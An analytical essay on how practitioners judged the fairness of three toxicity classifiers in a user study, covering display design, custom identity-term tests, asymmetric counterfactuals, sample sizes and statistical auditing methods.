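The design of the group screen may have made A look fairer than it was. Each metric for a group had a triangle next to it, which was green if the model did better on that group than on all comments and red if it did worse. A larger triangle meant a larger difference. Group fairness requires similar performance across groups, so a fair model has small triangles of either colour. But people who know these triangles from share prices are used to reading green as good.

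Model A over-flagged comments containing "african", "african american" or "black". This gave it a high toxic accuracy on those comments (94.2%, above its overall figure) and a low non-toxic accuracy (59.5%). In the full dataset, roughly 21% of comments with these words are toxic. At that rate, 1,000 such comments would include 210 toxic ones, of which A would flag 198, and 790 harmless ones, of which it would flag 320. More than 60% of the comments it flagged would be harmless. Anyone who counted the green triangle in A's favour was therefore crediting the model for a result of over-flagging.

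At least one participant seems to have done so. This person chose A because they wanted a fairer model, and praised its "great recall" increase for minorities (recall is another name for toxic accuracy). But the triangles' influence is only a hypothesis, because everyone saw the same ones and there is no comparison group without them. People may have chosen A simply because they cared most about catching abuse, the reason 17 of them had given before any triangle appeared.

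Experiments with other displays make the hypothesis plausible. Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, asked people to choose between two models that invested money. One gave men and women the same return, while the other paid more on average but favoured one gender. In an experiment with 209 people, bar charts showed the returns, sometimes with the warning "This robot is unfair to a specific gender". People chose the fair model 38.0% of the time without a warning, 54.2% when the warning stood above the biased model, and 25.4% when it stood above the fair one, even though the bars showed that the warning on the fair model was false.

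Gaba and colleagues' results for the form of the display are less clear. In the first experiment, with 1,326 people, 49.8% of choices went to the fair model when the returns appeared as text and 34.8% when they appeared as bars. In the second, with 410 people and fewer combinations of returns, the fair model received 42.7% of choices with bars and 41.0% with text, and changing the colour or direction of the bars made little difference. Gaba and colleagues argue that the two experiments are not comparable because the second covered only part of the range, but the advantage of text must still depend on which numbers people are comparing. The colours they tried stood for men and women, not for better and worse, so the experiment is little evidence of how red and green triangles affect choices. The warning is more similar to a green triangle because both put a ready-made judgement beside the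 data, though the warning is far more explicit.

The triangles don't explain why C beat B by 12 to 2. Two participants' comments suggest that they reached opposite conclusions from the same screen. One judged C better on the first two groups and B better on the third, and chose C because the third group was smaller. The other thought B had the best metrics for two groups, and chose B. The formatting may also have mattered. The screen showed the highest value of each metric in bold and underlined the second highest, even when they differed by only a tenth of a point, which could make two nearly equal models look clearly different. Bold also marked the highest performance in a group, not the smallest gap between that group and everyone else. The effect of the formatting is also a guess, since all participants saw the bold type and there was no one to compare them with.

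### Four sentences, or one percentage

After the third task, all 16 people who chose B said that changing the identity term did not change its output. This was true of the four sentences on screen, but over the whole dataset B was consistent on 73.6% of comments and C on 72.3%, so four other sentences might have made C look just as consistent.

A model can also be consistent on harmless sentences by flagging very little, and one that never flagged anything would pass this test perfectly. One participant who chose A complained that B "predicts everything as nontoxic" and thought that most of the sentences were a little toxic. Another thought that none of them were, and concluded that B was the most accurate. Both were judging correctness rather than consistency, and they reached different conclusions because they disagreed about whether the sentences were toxic. Ashktorab and colleagues acknowledge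 that they did not check whether participants agreed about what counts as toxic.

A rate calculated from many texts depends less on the choice of sentences. In *NOMATTERXAI*, Nguyen, Michels and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could judge bias from such a rate. Their software replaces words with others of the same kind, such as "he" with "she", and searches for altered texts on which a classifier's output hardly changes. They applied it to the gender words in 500 comments and summarized each model's result in one sentence, such as that the system's decisions "remained the same for 1.8% of the time" no matter how the genders in the text changed.

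The researchers recruited 149 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and excluded 29 who had rushed or failed a check question. Each worker saw the sentences for two models and picked the less biased one. Workers did better than chance on all three pairs of models. The published test statistics imply that about 64%, 72% and 90% of answers were correct. Oddly, accuracy was highest for the pair whose measured bias differed least (4.8 points) and lowest for the pair that differed most (16.4 points).

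These workers had a much easier task than the practitioners. The instructions stated that an unbiased system does not change its decision when the gender changes, so the workers only had to pick the higher percentage. They did not have to choose a fairness standard or weigh it against missed abuse, and the screen did not show how often either model was right. The experiment is evidence that people can rank models by a percentage once somebody has explained what it means.

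The sentence's wording is also questionable. Read literally, 1.8% means that changing the gender words reversed 98% of the model's decisions. The figure is more likely the software's success rate, which counts an altered text as a success only if the model's confidence moved by no more than 5 points and the text stayed close to the original in meaning. If so, the workers could rank the models correctly and still greatly overestimate how biased each one was.

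### Did the view cause the change?

Ashktorab and colleagues write in their results that a view "can highly influence decision-makers", but in their limitations section they write that "we do not investigate the impact of viewing a certain type of fairness metric". They meant the first three tasks as a tutorial for the fourth, and they leave the effect of order to future work. The more cautious statement fits the study's design better. Participants clearly changed their choices as the evidence changed, but the study can't isolate what any one view contributed.

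Participants had already studied the overall and group metrics when they saw the sentences, so their move to B could be a response to the sentences alone or to everything they had seen so far. They had also spent longer thinking about toxicity, and they may have assumed that a new answer was expected when researchers repeated the question after showing new information. A control group that answered the same question several times without new metrics would have shown how many people switch anyway.

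The fixed order of the tasks may also have influenced the final choice. Participants began their own tests straight after the sentence task, in which B had done best, and B was still ahead when they finished. If they had seen the sentences second and the groups third, C might have started the last task with the advantage. The sentence task did not determine everyone's choice, though, since at least five people abandoned B during their own tests.

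Other researchers have separated some of these influences. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) showed 80 online workers the same data, with half of the workers seeing scatterplots and half seeing written summaries. The workers decided whether an algorithm should use particular facts about people, such as their age or the size of their loan, to predict reoffending or unpaid loans. The researchers varied which scenario came first. Text made people more willing than scatterplots did to use facts specific to the decision, such as the loan amount, but less willing to use demographic facts such as age. Both groups judged the same facts, so the display is the most likely cause of the difference. Some of the people who saw scatterplots also said they had trouble reading them.

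Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024) ran the closest comparison involving skilled practitioners, reported in *JupyterLab in Retrograde*. They asked 51 data scientists to build a model that would approve or refuse loans, and randomly assigned 17 to each of three groups. One group received notifications about fairness problems throughout the work, one received them only near the end, and one received none.

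| | Throughout | Near the end | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants whose final model used race or gender | 5 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| Gap in F1 score between racial groups | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

The F1 score combines the share of applicants who should get a loan that the model approves with the share of its approvals that are correct. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest F1 scores among the racial groups.

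The first row suggests that timing matters. People who learned about the problem late could still go back and remove race and gender from their models, but most did not. One said the notifications hadn't counted fully because "they only popped up at the end". The second row shows a smaller difference between early and late notifications, perhaps because both of those groups saw the report comparing racial groups at about the same stage. Harrison and colleagues warn that 17 people per group are too few for reliable statistical comparisons, so these numbers are only suggestive, but they are a reason to consider the effect of order in a study where everyone sees the group metrics before the sentences.

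An experiment on the three toxicity models could use the same approach. Researchers would randomly assign practitioners to see the overall metrics alone, with the group results, or with the sentences, and ask each person only once which model to deploy. They would shuffle the names A, B and C, and tell participants in advance whether flagged comments go to a moderator or disappear. To measure the effect of order, they would show other participants both the group results and the sentences, half of them in each order. Each participant would see a different random sample of sentences from the dataset, so that no single set of four sentences could decide the result.

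Testing whether the triangles affect people's choices would require another comparison, with the same group results in every version. Some participants would see red and green triangles, some would see grey ones whose size showed only the gap, and some would see plain numbers. If they do, more people should choose A in the red and green version than in the others. The bold type could be varied independently in the same way.

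Such experiments need many more people than the 24 practitioners in the original study. Researchers would need about 58 participants in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 25% in the share who choose a given model.

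## What practitioners typed when they could test anything

In the first three tasks, the 24 practitioners judged the toxicity classifiers on evidence the researchers had picked, but in the fourth they could pick their own. For each of the ten tests, participants chose between a group and a template, and either used a ready-made example or typed something new. Ashktorab and colleagues collected the results in a panel beside the page, so participants could scroll back through everything they had tried.

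Participants tended to begin with the ready-made groups, but they customized most of their tests. They ran 62 tests on groups they had defined and 97 on templates in which they had changed the sentence, the identity terms or both. Together, these make up 159 of 240 tests, or about two thirds, assuming everyone ran exactly ten.

### From entry to output

One participant created a custom group from the phrases "elderly, old people, old person". The tool showed how many comments contained at least one of these phrases and how many of those comments were toxic. For each of the three models, it also showed the same four metrics and triangles as in the earlier group task. This gave the participant twelve percentages, each covering the three phrases together.

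A template test produced a separate result for each identity term. One example screen used a supplied sentence, a sarcastic reply to someone called Brock: "yeah, and the ___ man is always innocent, even when he's guilty".

| Term in the blank | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| bisexual | Toxic | Non-toxic | Toxic |
| jewish | Non-toxic | Non-toxic | Non-toxic |
| white | Toxic | Non-toxic | Non-toxic |

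Only Model B gave the same answer every time, so a participant looking for consistency would have preferred it. One participant liked this display because two labels were easier to judge than a percentage, for which it is hard to say how good is good enough. But labels hide differences between scores on the same side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this display would have shown "Non-toxic" for both versions of the sentence that Perspective scored at 4% with "Emily" and 21% with "Shaniqua".

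### Groups that pooled different identities

The 62 custom groups covered race, ethnicity, religion, sexuality, gender identity, age, disability, social class, politics and occupation. Many of the words participants typed were not among the 50 identity terms that the researchers had used to train Model B for consistency. The missing words included "poor", "lowerclass", "sex worker", "mormon", "hindu" and "korean".

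Words like these make a harder test because a model trained to treat some terms alike may not treat others alike. Garg and colleagues trained a model to give nearly equal scores to harmless comments whichever of 35 terms they contained. The average gap in scores fell from 0.140 to 0.002 for those terms, but only from 0.091 to 0.076 for terms left out of the training. Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, found a milder version of the same problem. Their classifier, trained for consistency on the 50 terms, gave the same label to both texts in 98.3% of test pairs made with those terms and 89.1% of pairs made from a much longer list, compared with 78.4% and 81.3% for an ordinary classifier. Somebody who tests only the terms on the developer's list will overestimate the improvement.

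Ashktorab and colleagues also looked at how the words within each group were related:

- In 81% of the groups, the words named different identities in one category, such as "liberal, democrat, progressive, socialist".
- In 14%, they were near-synonyms, such as the three phrases for old people.
- In 5%, they crossed categories. One participant combined "BIPOC", an abbreviation for Black, Indigenous and people of colour, with "transgender".

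The boundary between the first two types is a matter of judgement. The researchers place the four political words on different sides of the spectrum, but many Americans would put all of them on the left and might call them similar.

Pooling different identities can hide a difference that a fairness test should find. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments. The political group matches 1,000 harmless comments, of which 900 contain "liberal", "democrat" or "progressive" and 100 contain "socialist". If the model flags 63 of the 900 and 37 of the 100, it has flagged 10% of the group, the same as its overall rate. The screen would show a non-toxic accuracy of 90% and no difference from the full dataset, although a harmless comment containing "socialist" is about five times as likely to be flagged as one containing the other words (37% against 7%).

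The most frequent word in a group also dominates the result. The study's ready-made group for sexual minorities contained seven terms. In the training data, 6,250 comments contain "gay" and 110 contain "bisexual". Even allowing for comments that contain several terms, "gay" appears in at least 60% of the group's comments and "bisexual" in less than 2%. If the comments used for testing have similar proportions, a model could misjudge every comment containing "bisexual" and the group's accuracy would fall by no more than about two points.

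Near-synonyms are safer to pool because they describe the same people and together match more comments, but they aren't interchangeable. In the training data, 19% of comments with "transgender" are toxic, compared with 10% of those with "trans", perhaps partly because "trans" also appears in phrases like "trans fat".

A comma in the group box meant "or", so groups that crossed categories, such as "BIPOC, transgender", matched comments containing either term. Anyone who wanted to know how the model treated comments about transgender people of colour got a result for two much larger sets of comments.

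Participants usually listed different identities in the templates too, such as "white, black, hispanic". That was the right way to use a template, because each term got its own row. Both boxes took comma-separated lists, so some participants may have typed a list into the group box expecting a comparison and got an average instead, but the researchers did not ask about this.

### Templates that kept the supplied sentence

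In 54 of the 97 custom template tests, participants kept one of the two supplied sentences and changed only the identity terms. The supplied sentences were the one about the guilty man and "more evidence that trump's ban on ___ immigration is a good idea". Participants wrote new sentences for the other 43 tests, an average of fewer than two per participant.

Most of the new sentences were plainly toxic, like "I want to kill all the ___", or plainly harmless, like one about working people "building a movement to take on corporate greed". Everyone agrees on the right answer for sentences like these, so the participant can check whether the model is correct as well as consistent. But they are also easy to classify, and when all three models agree, the test does not help anyone choose between them. "I had a hard time coming up with sentences," one participant wrote, adding that none of the models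 had flagged the ones they tried.

A few people tried to write harder inputs. One wanted to see whether "honest, respectful discussion of potentially loaded topics" would be flagged, because they worried that moderation could shut such discussion down. Another wrote "more nuanced sentences on controversial topics" and decided that Model C was the most balanced.

A template with a single blank also limits what a tester can discover. Garg and colleagues give the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", in which two words have to change together. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), swapping identity terms lowered Perspective's scores by an average of 0.08, while having a language model rewrite the text lowered them by 0.15. Rewriting may therefore reveal score changes that a swap would miss, but it also changes more of the sentence, so a larger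 difference is harder to attribute to identity.

### Where the ideas came from

Ashktorab and colleagues asked participants why they had chosen their inputs and sorted the answers into seven themes, without reporting how many people gave each.

Some participants thought of groups that often face discrimination and typed words such as "gay" and "African American". This is a sensible start, since toxicity classifiers have often over-flagged comments containing such words. But a tester who types only minority terms has nothing to compare them with and may miss majority terms that are also over-flagged. In the training data, 22% of comments containing "white" are toxic, about the same as for "black" (23%) and "muslim" (22%) and nearly twice the share for "jewish" (12%). On the example screen, Model A flagged the sentence when it contained "white" but not when it contained "jewish".

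Others went through the common racial categories or used what they called synonyms and antonyms, such as "white" and "black". These inputs allow a comparison, but they cover only the categories that come to mind first, which are the ones developers are most likely to have checked already.

One participant had often seen obviously toxic comments get past filters, so they tested the model with comments of that kind. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) argues that ordinary users find harms that formal audits miss because they encounter a system in daily life, where social dynamics and changing norms affect how it behaves. Personal experience can also tell testers what the right answer is, for example whether a word is an insult or a friendly greeting within a community. But it can also narrow what they test. Someone who has mainly seen abuse get through will look for missed abuse, and may never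 test whether the model removes harmless comments by people unlike them.

Current events gave people sentences that sounded like real comments and were too recent for the models to have seen in training. One participant wrote about a viral video from the Sesame Place theme park that July, in which a character rejected two little girls who idolized it. Another took words from recent news articles that they considered neutral, and praised the actress Nichelle Nichols for showing "the extraordinary power of ___ women". But a sentence about a real event can stop making sense when the tester changes the group it mentions. Nichols was Black, so the sentence about her makes sense with "black" but is baffling with "white". If a model's answer changed, the tester could not tell whether the cause was the group or the odd sentence.

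Participants who tried to trick the models chose words like "cheese" and "short", which are harmless in most sentences and insulting in some. This can reveal that a model relies on single words rather than context. It reveals little about fairness unless the word is connected with a group, because a model that mistakes a comment about cheese for abuse isn't treating anybody worse than others. Participants also drew on hate speech and expletives, which test whether a model detects open abuse but not whether it detects contempt in polite language. Perspective's first testers found that it often missed such contempt.

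### When the answer should change

Nearly all these template tests assume that a fair model gives the same answer whatever the identity term. This assumption does not apply to what Garg and colleagues call asymmetric counterfactuals, pairs of sentences in which changing the group changes the meaning or the amount of harm. "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" are one such pair. "Black power" and "white power" are another, since the second is a white supremacist slogan.

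A tester who treats every change of output as unfair will get the verdict backwards on these pairs. Of three hypothetical models that read "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", one flags only the first sentence, one flags both and one flags neither. The first model is right both times, but it is the only one that fails the consistency test. The model that flags neither passes, although it leaves up an insult aimed at gay people. Garg and colleagues warn that requiring equal predictions in such cases can harm the more vulnerable group.

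Developers can cause this harm by accident when they try to fix a model. Garg and colleagues expected asymmetric pairs to be rarer among harmless comments, so they trained one version to give both comments in a pair equal scores only when the original was harmless. The model learned to ignore identity terms in toxic comments too, where some differences were justified, and the average gap between scores there fell from 0.241 to 0.029.

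How often the answer should change depends on how the pairs are made. Dorner and colleagues took 500 random pairs of comments, produced by word swaps and by language models, and had five crowdworkers judge each pair. For 78.8% of the pairs, the majority thought both versions deserved the same treatment. The researchers also trained a classifier to find pairs that deserve different treatment. It often picked pairs in which an identity term had replaced "boy" or "man". In one, a question to "You boys" about not going fishing on vacation became a question to "You Hindus", which can sound like mockery. The classifier also picked pairs in which the software had failed and produced a sentence unrelated to the original. In a separate sample of plain word swaps between men and women, Christians and Muslims, or black and white people, the majority wanted equal treatment for 97.5% of pairs. Expecting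 the same answer is therefore a reasonable default for simple swaps, but a poor one for jokes, insults and stereotypes.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found the same assumption throughout the testing of large language models. A model that ignored differences between groups could pass 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed. They wrote questions for which the right answer depends on the group, such as whether "What do Africans do to buy food? Take loans" is more harmful than the same joke about Europeans. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b had nearly perfect scores on two popular fairness tests in late 2024, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. Prompts that told models to avoid bias usually lowered their scores on questions where the groups should be distinguished. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the answers rest on the disputable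 value judgment that a remark does more harm when it matches a stereotype.

Ashktorab and colleagues found no asymmetric sentences among those their participants tested. They don't explain why, but there are several likely reasons. To write such a sentence, participants had to think of a stereotype or an insult that works against one group but not another, then type it into a researcher's tool. Plain sentences are quicker to write and leave no doubt about the right answer. Participants had also just finished a task in which 16 of the 24 preferred Model B because its answers did not change, and they may have applied the same standard in their own tests.

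Arguably, practitioners did test an asymmetric sentence, because the researchers had supplied one. With "white" in the blank, the remark about the man who is always innocent reads as a complaint that the courts favour white men. With "jewish", it can read as the old slander that Jews escape justice. On the example screen, all three models classified the Jewish version as non-toxic. If it is toxic, all three were wrong, and Model B missed an antisemitic remark despite being perfectly consistent on this sentence. People who reused the sentence could easily have overlooked this, since they never had to specify the right answer in the tool.

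### Why people preferred the ready-made tests

At the end, participants ranked the four kinds of test by how much each had helped them judge the models' fairness. They ranked both ready-made views above both custom ones, with the ready-made groups first and the custom groups last. One participant found it "very helpful to see the drops in accuracy" for comments that mention minority groups. The main complaint about the custom views was that inventing inputs took effort. One participant thought it was "cool to experiment" with their own words but had trouble thinking of them fast enough, and asked for examples of groups beyond religion and ethnicity.

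The ranking is good evidence of which tests people found easy and informative, but not of which tests gave them a more accurate picture. The models performed differently on the ready-made groups, so those views were bound to show differences. The ready-made groups also covered terms that Models B and C had been trained on. A custom group such as "sex worker" might show nothing striking and still be more useful, because nobody had prepared the models for it. Participants did say in their general feedback that they enjoyed customizing the tests, and one felt "a little empowered".

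### The design advice

Based on these results, Ashktorab and colleagues recommend, among other things, showing context, such as the comments before and after the one being tested. This would help with real comments, and with a sentence like the reply to Brock, whose meaning depends on what Brock had said. It would help less with an invented sentence unless the user also invented a conversation around it.

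For custom groups, they suggest an indicator of how similar the matching comments are and how far the words overlap. This could warn someone who had combined "Hindu" and "lesbian", but it would not reveal that a model treats "socialist" worse than "democrat", because the model's errors could differ greatly even if the comments were very similar. A separate row for each word, with the number of comments it matched, would show both that difference and whether a word like "gay" dominates the group.

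They also propose a metric for asymmetric counterfactuals, to prompt users to test sentences that are toxic only for some groups. Such a metric is difficult to calculate automatically. Dorner and colleagues used about 5,500 human judgements to train classifiers to recognise pairs of sentences that deserve different treatment. The best classifier had a balanced accuracy of 66.7%, where guessing gives 50%, and missed more than half of those pairs. *TIDE* (2023) describes a cruder rule that swaps identities only where the identity is not expected to affect the label.

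A simpler tool could ask the user to mark each version of the sentence as toxic or harmless before showing any output, and then count the model's errors against those marks. An experiment on language models gives some indirect support for separating the two steps. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models decide whether a situation justified treating groups differently before they answered the question itself. On questions where different treatment was right, this method scored best of five in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. It didn't always help, since correcting a model's first answer sometimes didn't improve its final one. The experiment didn't test whether people would benefit from the same order of questions.

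The advice to recruit diverse teams rests on the finding that participants drew on their own experience. The advice is plausible, and *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) also credits users' lived experience with finding problems that experts had overlooked, though it notes that supporting such users well remains a challenge. But Ashktorab and colleagues did not compare diverse teams with uniform ones or report whether participants from different backgrounds typed different things, so their results don't show how much a more varied team would find.

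Their recommendation to provide more test cases follows from the ranking, but it is also the riskiest. Ashktorab and colleagues acknowledge that the supplied examples may have influenced what people wrote, and the 54 reused sentences make this hard to doubt. Crowdworkers who write questions for AI datasets show the same tendency. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) describes a dataset about the duration of events. Every example in its instructions contained "how long", and so did 87.6% of the questions workers wrote. When the researchers repeated the task without examples for this dataset and one other, the most common pattern became much rarer.

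A tool could reduce this influence by asking for a user's own ideas before showing examples, and by varying the examples between users. It could also suggest subjects instead of finished sentences. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (2023) presents Weaver, a tool that uses a language model to list concepts related to the one under test, because testers left to themselves tend to explore only a small area around their first idea. Suggested subjects can steer people too, but they leave the wording to the user. Ashktorab and colleagues propose a controlled study of how different supplied examples affect what people test. Such a study should include a group that sees no examples, since the 24 practitioners had seen three ready-made groups and four ready-made sentences before typing anything.

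## What ten chosen inputs can establish

Each of the 24 practitioners had ten tests to compare the three toxicity models. Ten tests can expose a large fault but reveal little about a small one, and their value also depends on how the inputs are chosen. It is easiest to calculate what ten tests can show when the inputs are random.

### Ten comments drawn at random

Ashktorab and colleagues measured each model's prediction consistency, which is also the chance that the model's prediction for a randomly drawn comment stays the same when a tester tries every identity term in it. The chance that this happens for several randomly drawn comments is the consistency raised to the power of the number of comments. For Model A and five comments, it is 0.497⁵, or 3%.

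| Chance of seeing no change in | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 comment | 49.7% | 73.6% | 72.3% |
| 5 comments | 3.0% | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| 10 comments | 0.1% | 4.7% | 3.9% |

A tester who tries five comments will almost always see Model A change its answer. But about one in five such testers would see no change in Model B's answers, although it changes its answer on more than a quarter of all comments.

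A tester who has seen ten comments without a change can turn the calculation round and ask how high the true rate of change, p, could still be. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten unchanged answers are therefore compatible with a model that changes its answer on 26% of comments, almost exactly Model B's rate. To lower the limit to 5%, the tester would need 59 comments without a change, and to lower it to 1%, 299.

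Comparing two models takes more comments, especially when the models are similar. With separate random samples, the standard formula for the number of comments per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two consistency rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For A and B, which are 24 points apart, n is 61. For B and C, the difference is 0.7362 − 0.7225 = 0.0137 and the sum in square brackets is 0.395, so n is 7.85 × 0.395 ÷ 0.000188, or about 16,500. With ten comments per model, B would look more consistent roughly 43% of the time, C would look more consistent 37% of the time, and they would tie in the rest.

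Running both models on the same comments, as the study's tool did, would require fewer comments, because the only ones that would then show a difference between the models are those on which exactly one is inconsistent. If these made up 10% of comments, a total of about 4,200 comments would be enough. Few people would test that many by hand, and a difference of 1.4 points may not be worth the effort.

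### Three terms instead of fifty

These figures assume that the tester tries all 50 identity terms in each comment, but participants in the sentence task saw only three per sentence. Suppose a model flags a comment with 5 of the 50 terms and passes it with the other 45. A participant who sees three terms picked at random can detect the inconsistency only if they include at least one from each group, which happens 28% of the time. The chance falls to 6% if only one term changes the answer, and reaches only 77% if the terms split 25 and 25.

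This makes a clean run much less informative. If all of Model A's inconsistent comments had the 5-to-45 split, the chance of seeing no change in five comments would rise from 3% to 47%. Testers are more likely to find an inconsistency if they pick terms they expect the model to treat very differently, such as "gay" and "american". If the model treats all three chosen terms alike, the tester will see no change, however many comments they try.

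### Groups with almost no comments

The percentage from a test on a custom group may summarise thousands of comments or only two, so such a test is not necessarily safer than one on ten chosen inputs. The tool searched a validation set, a set of labelled comments for checking models after training. The published word counts come from the training data instead, but they show how rare some terms are.

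| Term | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | Effect of one missed toxic comment on toxic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nonbinary | 0 | 2 | no value exists |
| taoist | 0 | 5 | no value exists |
| latinx | 0 | 12 | no value exists |
| latina | 6 | 50 | 17 points |
| paralyzed | 7 | 164 | 14 points |
| bisexual | 22 | 88 | 5 points |
| black | 4,470 | 14,830 | 0.02 points |

For "nonbinary" and "taoist", toxic accuracy is zero divided by zero, so any toxic accuracy or balanced accuracy shown on the screen would be meaningless.

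Groups with a few toxic comments are more likely to mislead, because the tool can calculate every metric for them. Model B's overall accuracy on toxic comments is 81.7%, calculated from its balanced and non-toxic accuracy. Suppose it were equally accurate on toxic comments containing "paralyzed", and the validation set had seven of them. It would have a 24% chance of catching all seven, and the tool would then show a green triangle for an 18-point improvement. It would also have a 12% chance of catching four or fewer, which would produce a red triangle for a drop of about 25 points or more. The smallest groups would therefore tend to get the largest triangles by chance.

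The labels add more uncertainty. Half of the comments had four raters or fewer, and a comment counted as toxic if its average rating was at least 0.5. With four raters, two toxic votes were enough, so one rater judging differently could have reduced a group of seven toxic comments to six.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a toxic accuracy of 90% in one group and 80% in another, a tester needs about 200 toxic comments in each group. Even in the 1.8 million training comments, 27 of the 50 terms have fewer than 200 toxic comments. A fairness tool could leave out the percentage for a group that is too small, or show the range of values the data allow.

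### One failure against a rate

The calculations so far apply to random samples, but the practitioners wrote or selected their inputs. Some claims survive this and others don't.

A single sentence can refute the claim that a model never changes its answer when the identity term changes. It doesn't matter whether the tester found the sentence by luck, from experience or by trying to trick the model, because anyone with access to the same model can repeat the test. One failure is also enough to refute the claim that a model never flags harmless comments, provided people agree the comment is harmless.

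A rate describes a whole set of comments, so estimating it requires a sample in which every comment in the set had a known chance of appearing. One tester might type ten ambiguous sentences and see Model B change its answer on eight, while another types ten plain greetings and sees no change. Both would be reporting their results accurately, but neither 80% nor 0% would be an estimate of B's rate on real comments, which is 26%. More inputs chosen the same way would not help, because a thousand plain greetings would only measure more precisely how B handles plain greetings.

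For the same reason, the 26% limit does not apply to ten hand-picked sentences. If none of them produces a change, the true rate on real comments could be anything short of 100%. Finding no changes is still some informal evidence if the tester knows where such models usually fail and chose sentences to test those cases. It therefore matters whether people do choose tests that could prove them wrong.

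### The rule behind 2, 4, 6

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The students tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them, and after each set he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

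The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most students thought of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. A student with this idea might try 6, 8, 10 and learn that it fits. Every other set that goes up by two also fits, so no test of this kind can reveal the mistake. Trying 2, 4, 7 would reveal it, because the student expects a "no" and gets a "yes".

Only six students were right the first time they announced a rule. They had tried eight sets on average, compared with 3.7 for the 22 who were wrong. Of those 22, 15 had tried no sets that conflicted with the reasons they had given. After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted it in 16 of 31 cases. Students may have announced rules too early partly because his instructions asked them to use as few sets as possible.

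If a fairness tester types only minority terms, and the model flags harmless sentences with "gay" and "muslim", the tester can't tell whether it over-flags minority terms in particular or any word common in heated arguments, including "white".

### When it makes sense to test what you expect

People tend to examine cases in which they expect to find the property they are looking for. Klayman and Ha (1987) named this habit the positive test strategy in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They defend it, arguing that a good test is likely to prove the tester wrong, and that positive tests often do this better than tests of cases where the tester doesn't expect to find the property.

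Suppose a model wrongly flags 60 of the 100 harmless comments that mention religion and 40 of the 900 that don't. A tester believes that it wrongly flags exactly the comments that mention religion. A positive test, on a comment that mentions religion, has a 40% chance of contradicting this belief, while a test on one of the other comments has a 4.4% chance. To be 95% sure of finding a contradiction, the tester would need 6 positive tests or 66 tests on the other comments.

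The advantage here is ninefold because 10% of the comments have the fault and 90% don't. In general it is (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of cases with the fault, as long as the tester's idea covers about as many cases as the fault does. Wason's students failed because their idea was much too narrow. The advantage also disappears when the fault is common. Model A changed its answer on half of all comments, so positive tests would give no advantage to a tester trying to work out which ones.

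The choice of tests also depends on which mistake is worse. Positive tests show where a suspicion is too broad, and tests elsewhere show what it has missed. Klayman and Ha say that when missing a case is the worse error, as with a serious infectious disease, people should look among the cases they believe are clear. Overlooking a group that a model treats badly is arguably this kind of error, so a tester with ten tests should use some of them on groups they expect the model to handle well.

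Starting from known failures is a quicker way to find problems the tester didn't suspect. In the example, 40 of the 100 wrongly flagged comments have nothing to do with religion, so each one the tester reads has a 40% chance of revealing such a problem. A tool that has labelled comments could list its model's errors for this purpose.

Describing the task differently may also help. Klayman and Ha report a version of the number task in which every set belonged to one of two named classes, DAX or MED, instead of fitting or not fitting a rule. People did much better because they looked for examples of both classes, although they used even fewer negative tests. A fairness tool could likewise ask users to describe both the comments a model gets wrong and the ones it gets right, and to test each description.

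### Betting that a model is unfair

Better-chosen inputs still don't give the user a rate. To get one, the user has to leave part of the choice to chance, and several research teams have built audits that combine deliberate and random choices. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) designed one that lets the auditor check results as they arrive and stop at any time. With an ordinary test, an auditor who checks after every few results and stops at the first striking one will raise false alarms far more often than the stated 5%.

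Their method imagines a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model is unfair. To audit over-flagging, each round would use two randomly drawn harmless comments, one that names the group and one that doesn't. Write Ŷ₁ and Ŷ₀ for the model's answers on them, with 1 for flagged and 0 for not flagged. Before seeing the answers, the gambler chooses a stake λ between −½ and ½. The round then multiplies the gambler's wealth by

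1 + λ(Ŷ₁ − Ŷ₀)

If the model flags both kinds of comment equally often, gains and losses balance on average, whatever the stakes. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 to at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every round and declare the model unfair if the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Suppose a model flags 30% of the harmless comments that name a group and 7.5% of the others. With a constant stake of ½, wealth grows by half when the model flags only the comment about the group (28% of rounds), halves when it flags only the other comment (5%), and otherwise stays the same. Wealth would reach 20 after roughly 40 rounds. Ten rounds would be enough only if the model flagged only the group's comment eight times before it first flagged only the other. Chugg and colleagues' gambler starts with a stake of zero and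 adjusts it as results arrive, which takes longer but means nobody has to guess in advance which group the model treats worse. Halving the gap between the groups roughly quadruples the number of rounds.

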